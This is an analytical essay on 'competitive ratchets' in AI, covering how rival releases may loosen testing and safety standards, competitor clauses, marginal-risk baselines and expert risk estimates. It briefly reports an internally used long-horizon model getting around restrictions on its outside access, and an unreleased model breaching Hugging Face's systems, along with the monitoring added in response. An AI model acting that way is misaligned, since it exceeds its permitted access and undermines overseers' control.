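# Competitive ratchets in AI: when one company's release sets the floor for its rivals

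## What a competitive ratchet is and how to recognise one

In a competitive ratchet, one company loosens a standard, its rivals copy the change, and the looser standard stays in place after the original reason for copying it has gone. In AI, the standard might be how long a developer tests a model before release, or which kinds of pictures an image generator will produce. The name comes from the ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction.

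The companies involved develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, along with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They sell similar products to many of the same customers. When one of them releases something the others had been holding back, the others have to decide whether to follow. In a ratchet, the companies that follow don't go back, so the initial copying is weak evidence of one, since it may last only a month.

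Developers release models in several ways. Most frontier models run on the developer's servers, and customers use them through an app or a paid connection, so the developer can change or withdraw them at any time. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters (the "weights"), which anyone can download, run and modify. In a staged release, the developer gives more people access, or releases larger versions, over time. Under restricted access, only vetted users, such as selected security teams, can use the model.

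A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety policy contains the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Both documents reflect a release norm, the shared expectation about what developers test, withhold or restrict before an AI system goes public. The floor is the least capability, openness or permissiveness that users and rivals now expect of a product. A ratchet raises this floor for products and weakens the release norm, which concerns precautions.

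### Where the idea comes from

The original ratchet was a problem in Soviet factories. Managers earned a bonus for meeting the annual output target and a larger one for beating it. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus for meeting the target at 40 to 60 percent of a manager's monthly salary. Planners based the next year's target on what the factory had just achieved, without a matching increase in materials, so a good year made the next target harder to meet. Managers adapted by ordering more inputs than they needed, hiding surplus output or taking care not to exceed the plan.

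*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) separated this problem from the simpler temptation to plead for a low target at the outset. Even a manager with an easy target has reason not to beat it by much, because this year's performance becomes the starting point for next year's plan. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) modelled the problem over many periods, with the enterprise weighing today's reward against tougher targets later. David Granick argued from statistics in 1980 that planners did not actually behave this way. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* answered him with East German data in which targets moved partly in response to performance.

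The version closer to the AI case comes from the history of government. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found in 1961 that British public spending jumped in crises and did not fall all the way back. Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, made the same argument about the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, the wars and the Great Depression produced government powers and institutions that long outlasted each crisis.

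Higgs compared the size of government after each crisis with the size it would have reached had it kept growing at its earlier pace. Government was already growing before each crisis, so a larger government afterwards would not by itself show that the crisis had a lasting effect. If the actual and projected paths eventually met, he would have called the whole episode transitory.

In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen used Sweden as evidence against Higgs. Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet it still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Cowen concluded that most of the growth in government would probably have happened without the wars. The same objection applies to AI companies. If every firm was about to loosen a standard anyway, the first firm to do so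 did not set off a ratchet.

### A four-part test

To call something a competitive ratchet, one needs evidence of four things:

1. A standard existed before the trigger, definite enough that an outsider could describe and date it.
2. A rival released a product, or adopted a practice, that broke with the standard.
3. Other firms matched it, fully or in part.
4. The looser standard persisted after the rival had withdrawn the trigger.

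In a hypothetical industry, four firms each test a new model for 20 weeks before release. One firm ships after 6 weeks, and the other three, worried about being late, cut their own testing to 8. The first firm later returns to 20 weeks. If the other three stay at 8 instead of also returning to 20, the industry has had a ratchet, because only habit now keeps their testing that short.

Real cases will often fall between a full ratchet and none. If the three settle at 14 weeks, they have restored 6 of the 12 weeks they cut, so half of the loosening has persisted. In general, if they settle at *s* weeks, the share that persists is (20 − *s*) / (20 − 8), which is 1 for a full ratchet and 0 for none.

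Under Higgs's comparison, the ratchet may explain only part of the fall in testing time from 20 weeks to 8. If better software would have cut everyone's testing to 12 weeks anyway, the ratchet explains only 4 of the 12 lost weeks, even if the three firms stay at 8. Nobody directly observes how long testing would have taken without the ratchet, so it has to be estimated, and people with different views of AI companies will estimate it differently.

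The first firm may also never go back. The others then stay at 8 weeks, but they are still under the pressure that put them there, so we can't tell what they would do without it. The loosening might be a ratchet, or it might be ordinary competition that would reverse within a quarter if the pressure ended. The fourth condition is unresolved, so the verdict is "not shown".

The other conditions are easy to get wrong too. A developer's written policy is the natural record of its standard, but the text changes, and not always openly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64 percent of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not properly identify what had changed. The figure falls to 30 percent if developers get credit for naming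 a commitment or its general class without giving the direction of the change. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones, at 70 percent against 52. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, anyone who relies on a firm's current policy to establish what it promised two years ago may get the earlier standard wrong.

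Close timing can be misleading evidence that one company is matching another. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, and within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. No firm trains a frontier model in a few days, so at most the launch date was a reaction. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, much as Soviet managers held back output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds the sequence consistent with that idea but finds no public evidence to confirm it.

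Convergence over a longer period is no safer as a sign of copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests what predicts a developer's new score in a given capability, using roughly this equation:

new score = ρ × (own previous score) + δ × (best rival's score) + adjustments for developer, capability and quarter

If firms were responding to their rivals, we would expect δ to be clearly positive. The estimate was −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, which is indistinguishable from zero, while ρ was 0.363. Developers improved most where they lagged, and the lag had more to do with their own weak previous model than with a strong competitor. These scores measure capability rather than safety standards, so the result does not count against ratchets as such, but it does mean that firms can become similar without copying one another.

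A standard can also slip, and stay lower, without any rival involved. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the booster seals for years. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until those urging delay had to prove the launch unsafe. This drift did not depend on a competitor. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers face the same drift, with commercial rivalry adding to it, and they may well be right. But drift inside one firm is a different problem from a ratchet between firms and would need a different remedy.

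### Weights, expectations and policies

The artefact, the expectation and the policy can all persist after a release, and some are much harder to undo than others.

The artefact is the model itself. Once people have downloaded its weights, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a developer can quickly switch off a model on its own servers. Users can also retrain their copies, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 as a case where such retraining can further compromise a model's safety protections. Of the three kinds of irreversibility, only this one is close to absolute. It is not yet a ratchet, though, because other firms can keep their own weights private. A downloaded model also matters less as newer ones overtake it.

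Users who have grown used to an assistant that does some task will notice when the next one refuses, and no company can remove that expectation by announcement. Higgs gave a similar explanation for why government stayed large: people who had lived through emergency controls learned to tolerate them, and some came to like them. Such habits can fade, but they do so slowly, and nobody controls when.

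A policy is what a firm permits, and in principle it is the easiest of the three to reverse, since the people who loosened it can tighten it in the next revision. But 75 percent of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, though we can't tell from the changes alone whether a rival prompted them. More recently, OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported changes to the company's safety practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was pausing some internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

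The fact that a model's weights are public does not by itself show that there is no point in anyone holding back. That conclusion may be true in a given case, but it needs its own evidence. People often overlook this when they argue about AI releases.

### How one firm's release reaches the others

Most plainly, a cautious firm can lose customers to a bolder one. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model in which that pressure makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. Users who stay may still come to treat a missing feature as a fault. Someone inside the firm can argue that the risk exists anyway, so holding back loses money and protects nobody. Courts and regulators can also judge a firm by industry custom, which makes it harder to require a precaution that the rest of the industry has dropped.

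The argument that the risk exists anyway relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats this added risk as minimal where an open model merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, though it also finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models against such a baseline. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small additions can be accepted without anyone having approved the total.

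Some developers have written this argument into their safety policies as a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, in an update that Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) covered. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions place real limits on relaxing a safeguard, but none requires OpenAI to restore it if the rival later adopts comparable safeguards. The fourth part of the test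 depends on whether the old safeguard is restored.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 contained a similar passage. The reasoning was that if another developer had already gone ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such clauses tie a firm's standard to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk.

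An industry's customary practice carries more weight when there are few other standards to judge a company by. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where firms race to market just as hard but regulation and liability raise the minimum standard. Liability for harm from AI is underdeveloped by comparison. Courts can still require more than customary practice, as in 1932, when an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, although few tugs then carried the radios that would have warned them. But a court that finds a whole industry careless needs a higher standard to apply, and in AI the people best placed to supply one mostly work for the developers.

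### Ten dates, 2019 to 2026

The disputed cases of loosening and tightening run from 2019, when OpenAI held back a text generator, to November 2026, when it described its own pacing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of its GPT-2 text model and begins a staged release, which it completes in November |
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion |
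| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model built for step-by-step reasoning |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI updates its Preparedness Framework, with a competitor clause |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts image editing in its chatbot Grok after users make sexualised pictures of real people |
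| April 2026 | Anthropic limits its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI says that it is pacing the development and release of its models |

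## The view that a rival's release lowers standards for good

On the most pessimistic view of AI competition, standards fall when one company releases a model that its rivals had thought too risky and no visible disaster follows. The next time someone at a rival firm asks for another month of testing, colleagues can cite that release to argue that the month is unnecessary. The firm would also lose users and revenue during the delay. Once every firm has cut its testing, the first to restore it would bear those losses alone and couldn't count on the others to follow.

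Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described this trap in an interview at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said the leading laboratories are "in a prisoners' dilemma" and that "a defector has some advantage". In this game theory problem, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

The dilemma explains why standards fall, but it doesn't produce a ratchet by itself. Suppose each of the four hypothetical firms that tested for 20 weeks would rather test for 8, even while the other three stay at 20. Then the 20-week standard was never stable, and if a law removed the reward for speed, the firms would have no reason to stay at 8. A ratchet requires something else that keeps the standard low after the reward is gone.

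Perhaps each firm is content to match the others, whether they do 20 weeks or 8. A single early release can then move the whole group from 20 to 8, and no firm gains by moving back alone. To return to 20, the firms need only believe one another's promises to do so. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would break those promises, so someone would have to enforce them.

Or perhaps people at the firms simply stop thinking of 8 weeks as short.

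### From *Challenger* to the AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues see this drift in what people regard as normal at both NASA and the AI developers. They take the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book examined the decision to launch *Challenger*. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued on an emergency call against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the seals in the booster rockets would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

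Vaughan concluded that the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe because earlier flights had returned safely. Nobody had to break a rule or weigh lives against a schedule for the launch to go ahead.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- A run of successes passes for evidence of safety, when it may only have been luck.
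- Warnings get stuck between departments and levels of management, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
- Outside overseers grow close to the organisations they oversee and stop checking their work independently.

The paper's closest case to a competitive ratchet is the Boeing 737 MAX, because it began as a response to a rival's product, the Airbus A320neo. Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was quicker and cheaper and spared airlines costly simulator training. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software was first meant to act only in rare situations, but Boeing later expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the aircraft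 crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

But in this account, Airbus hadn't lowered any safety standard. It had announced a more attractive plane, and Boeing took risks to keep up. A rival's release can evidently weaken another firm's precautions even if the rival gives it no careless example to follow. This is competitive pressure, but a ratchet also requires firms to copy a rival's lower standards.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a handful of laboratories compete so hard that they see any test that might delay a release as an obstacle. On this view, they also treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter checks on the next. Safety researchers may find problems that the people who decide on a release never hear about, and the laboratories write, carry out and enforce their own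 safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own plane.

Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was. NASA drifted away from mature procedures, but AI has no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If they are right, ratchets in AI will also be hard to prove, because there is no clear earlier standard to compare against.

The evidence for all this is thin, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their three historical cases (the third is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979) because investigators had documented them so well, and all three ended in disaster. The cases show how drift works, but not how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same drift in all five industries examined, from rail to healthcare. That evidence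 is broader, but the review collected studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it is unsurprising that it found some trace of drift.

As evidence about AI, the paper cites public resignations by safety researchers, revisions to safety policies, and the gap between how models score on tests and how they behave in use. It concedes that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would fit firms that were learning under difficult conditions. It also grants that AI developers know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. It lacks internal records from an AI lab and any systematic comparison of policy changes with the dates of rivals' releases.

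### Hassabis and Tegmark on the race

Hassabis has made the pessimists' case since before the paper appeared. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and that the world's record on climate did not "bode well". By April 2026 he was stressing how little one laboratory could do. "We're only one actor in this now," he said in remarks that Fortune (2026) published, counting five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese laboratories.

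At Stanford he said he would have preferred to build general AI slowly, in a shared research facility like the physics laboratory CERN, even if that took ten years longer. By his account, the commercial success of chatbots ended that possibility.

As a chief executive, Hassabis has an interest in blaming the race, because doing so explains away his own company's part in it. Still, he has proposed rules that would bind Google along with everyone else. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body that the industry would largely fund and the federal government would oversee. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. He wrote that the regime "could be ratcheted up" if the danger grew,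 and could even be used to coordinate a slowdown. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that the leaders of the other major laboratories agreed with the general direction.

Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, blames the AI companies themselves. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* in March 2026, shortly after Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. He argued that the companies had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Instead, he said, all of them "succumb to the incentives".

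Both sides could cite a dispute from the same weeks. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. That fits the pessimists' claim that if one firm refuses, another will step in. But Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so refusing also had benefits.

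### What 272 experts made of the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader sample of opinion. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

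The panel considered 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, panellists spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

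Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. It put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7 percent.

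That fall of about ten percentage points was among the largest for any of the risks, which gives little reason to think the panel saw racing as beyond control. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting estimates had more room to fall. They also left the countermeasures vague, so panellists may have had different policies in mind.

I would put more weight on the reasons than on the numbers.

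Only the 68 panellists who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics rated its severity, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The study also did not examine whether a lowered standard ever recovers.

One panellist expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Vaughan did not find this kind of knowing gamble at NASA. The two cases call for different remedies, because penalties might deter a firm that understands the danger but would do less to deter one that sincerely believes its model is safe.

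Another panellist thought that racing would be easy to reduce, at least within the industry. Developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. "It only requires a little bit of coordination," wrote this expert, who was less confident about rivalry between states. That may be right if the firms only need to trust one another's promises. Saeri and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that without external constraints, the developers best placed to reduce the risks have structural reasons not to.

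### Permanent, or reversible only from outside?

The pessimists' strong claim is that a standard lowered by competition never recovers. Their weaker claim is that it can recover only if something outside the market, such as a law, a regulator or a court, makes the firms restore it.

Hassabis and Tegmark both hold the weaker version. Hassabis supports a standards body, which would be pointless if lowered standards were permanent, and Tegmark thinks that public alarm about chatbots and teenagers could lead first to narrow testing laws and then to broader ones. Barkett and colleagues also seem to hold this version, since they wrote their paper in the hope that people could still interrupt the drift. In the cases they describe, investigators worked out what had gone wrong and reforms followed, which counts against the strong version. But they fear that a large enough AI failure might leave no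 chance to learn from it.

The strong version has more support for capabilities than for standards. A Delphi panellist wrote that once dangerous capabilities spread, "containment becomes infeasible". Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months such capabilities could be in open models beyond any government's control. Neither statement implies that firms could never return to longer testing.

The strong version fails as a universal rule if, even once, most of an industry clearly loosens a standard after a rival's release, then restores it and keeps it restored. Such a case would also refute the weaker version if the firms restored the standard without a legal requirement or a serious threat of one, perhaps because customers, insurers or an agreement among themselves gave them reason to.

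Threats have to count as outside force. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar order, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. No order had compelled OpenAI, but it would be odd to attribute its decision to the market. But if every accident and bad headline also counts as outside force, nothing could refute the weaker version.

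The two versions may also differ less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to lobby for weaker regulation. If they succeed, competition will have weakened the regulation that was supposed to reverse its effects.

### Did the release cause the fall?

Even if standards fell after a rival's release, the release may not have caused the fall. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test: policy changes should follow new safety information if firms are learning, and competitive events if they are normalising deviance. Zhu's count of weakened commitments isn't enough to tell which is happening, because learning can also justify a looser rule if tests show that a danger is smaller than people feared.

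Timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm's rivals release 12 notable models a year at random times. The chance that at least one appears in the 30 days before any given policy change is

1 − e^(−12 × 30/365) ≈ 0.63

About 63 percent of policy changes would come soon after a rival's release even if no firm paid attention to the others, so only a share well above that would suggest a connection.

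A common cause could produce the same pattern. Until the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, the Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI regulation, which made it easier for every American developer to loosen its standards. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing firms that compete directly with the company that moved first with firms that don't. If both groups loosen their standards at the same time, the rival's release probably wasn't the reason. Internal records of why a firm changed its policy would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

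Even good records might not show, in some cases, why a firm shortened its testing after a rival's uneventful release. The firm may have given in to competitive pressure, or it may have learned from the release that it had overestimated the risk.

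## The view that loosening corrects excessive caution

On a more favourable view of AI competition, standards often loosen because they were too strict to begin with. Developers write many of their restrictions before the public has used a model, so they have to guess which harms will follow, and some of those harms turn out smaller than they feared. Users also lose something under the restriction. While it stays in force, the firm can't see what people would do without it, but everyone can find out when a rival releases the same feature unrestricted.

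This complicates the four-part test of a ratchet, because a standard loosened by learning also persists. Suppose the four hypothetical firms discovered that 8 weeks of testing caught every problem that 20 weeks had caught. They would stay at 8 weeks whatever the first firm did next, and nobody should want them back at 20. So to show a ratchet, we need to know what the firms learned in the meantime as well as whether the looser standard outlasted its trigger.

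### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing early and often to learn from real use which safeguards it needs. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to avoid situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. It wanted the world to move gradually, through weaker systems, toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all kinds of mental work.

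OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest statement of this view. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, today's models would mainly be practice, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities warranted, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one. It thinks these differing expectations also explain why some people saw ChatGPT's launch as a setback, since they expected a jump, while others saw it as a chance to learn.

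The best evidence for this view is in an older paper. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first two years in which outside developers could build on GPT-3, the company's 2020 text model. OpenAI had worried most about covert propaganda campaigns. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier campaigns, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. When it tested longer outputs in a pilot study, it found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. Its staff came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

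Meanwhile OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The cap had inconvenienced honest users for little benefit, while OpenAI was slow to deal with some real misuse because it had no clear policy on it. By March 2022 it had also ended its waiting list, saying that it had grown more confident in its ability to catch abuse. (It gave a similar reason, experience with real use, for loosening its image rules in 2025.)

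This is a believable example of learning, though the company itself reported it and did not give the pilot's figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning by deployment also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

The GPT-2 example is weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2022 post, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and learned from each one, which he saw as iterative deployment. If he is right, GPT-2 is a poor example of the excessive caution that iterative deployment was supposed to correct. Brundage also feared that the new account tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to wait.

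OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. The company let its staff use a model designed to work alone for long periods, with limits and monitoring. The model did things that earlier tests had missed, including getting around restrictions on its access to the outside world. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

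That is good evidence that real use exposes problems testing misses. But the model stayed inside the company, where OpenAI could stop it at any moment, so the episode is a much stronger argument for a small, closely watched release than for opening a model to everyone because a rival has.

### Six steps for measuring what a release adds

Iterative deployment is a way to find out how harmful a model is. Under the marginal-risk argument, that harm should be compared with what people could already do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to the misuse of open-weight models, comparing them with closed models, web search and other existing tools. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

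Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk once those defences are taken into account.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
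6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the added risk from open models for two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the added risk low for finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded in using open models maliciously for it. Defenders could also use the same models, with better access to their own systems.

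By contrast, open image models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent, and good defences looked hard to find. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000. But people could retrain open models to depict a particular person, the retrained models took little skill to use, and many of the models could run on a phone.

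So the argument doesn't justify openness in every case. However, the results describe the models of early 2024. The conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Researchers would have to redo the analysis for the models of 2026, some of which Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted to vetted users.

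Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the six might still be right but hadn't shown an increase in risk. The studies hadn't shown that the risk was low either. A firm that relaxes a rule because "the harm proved small" may be making a claim about a harm that nobody has measured.

Restrictions have drawbacks that are just as easy to miss. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the output. But their framework has no step for weighing such benefits against the risk, and they say it can't settle a release decision by itself. It also covers only known kinds of misuse.

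A comparison made on release day can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after any material change to a model's training, its tools or how they release it.

### How ten acceptable releases add up

The main objection is that the baseline moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the baselines developers compare a new model with: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the firm's own previous model, or a competitor's.

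Some purely illustrative numbers show how much risk can build up when developers compare each model with the latest one on the market. Suppose a rule allows each release to add up to 5 percent to the risk already present, and every release uses its full allowance. After *n* releases,

risk = original risk × 1.05ⁿ

After ten releases, risk has risen by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without anyone breaking the rule. After fifteen, it has more than doubled. Four firms that each released four models a year would pass that point within a year.

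Alaga and Chen warned of this build-up in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) and found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. One alternative is to keep using a world with only 2023 technology as the baseline.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring each addition against that fixed limit. In the example, a limit 25 percent above the original risk would have stopped the fifth release.

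Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a 63 percent increase means less than one extra death a year if one was expected, but about 6,300 if 10,000 were expected.

The drift isn't inevitable either. The calculation assumes that defences don't improve, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that better ones could keep the added risk low even as models improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, ten releases would leave it about 2.5 percent below where it started. But a firm that checks only the risk it adds won't know whether the total is rising or falling.

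Comparing new systems with existing ones doesn't have to weaken standards. Under the GAMAB principle (French for "globally at least as good") in European transport regulation, a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. When engineers build a safer train, later trains have to match it. This baseline moves towards safety because regulators take it from the best existing systems, whereas in AI it may come from the riskiest model already publicly available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

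A bad baseline does more harm when a model's weights are open, because nobody can recall them. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

### Would the rivals have released anyway?

Defenders of a release can use the reasoning behind the competitor clauses and argue that the baseline would have risen even without that release. If ten firms are each about to release a model, one that withholds its own prevents at most a tenth of the releases and may prevent almost none of the harm.

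The reply depends on the word "regardless". Say that a firm's release adds 5 units of risk and that each of three rivals would add another 5 by releasing too. Ignoring the compounding, the full effect of the firm's decision is

own addition + 3 × (*p* − *q*) × 5

where *p* is the chance that a given rival releases if the firm does, and *q* is the chance if the firm holds back. If both are 80 percent, the rivals' plans don't depend on the firm, and it is right to count only its own 5 units. If its release raises the chance from 20 percent to 80, the full effect is 5 + 3 × 0.6 × 5, or 14 units. The firm has understated its contribution by almost two-thirds.

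Nobody can observe both the risk if a firm releases and the risk if it doesn't, because only one of these happens. The claim that rivals will release anyway can also become true because firms believe it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Every firm would then be right that its rivals were about to release, even though all of them might have waited if they had trusted one another.

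One more release can do harm even if it doesn't influence rivals. Williams and colleagues note that the danger of bad health advice, for example, probably grows with the number of people using a model. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone. The argument that "they would have done it anyway" is strongest for harms that need only one available model.

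Judging companies only by the risk each one adds can make every company in a reckless industry look nearly harmless. In an example based on figures from the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one of the developers it would be 96 percent, so each can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

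### Where standards should tighten again

If developers loosen standards because they are learning, they should also tighten them when a harm proves real. OpenAI accepts this in principle. In 2025 it wrote that it might limit a model to trusted users or a constrained setting if the model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* goes further and suggests that safety research could inform a decision about whether the whole field should slow down.

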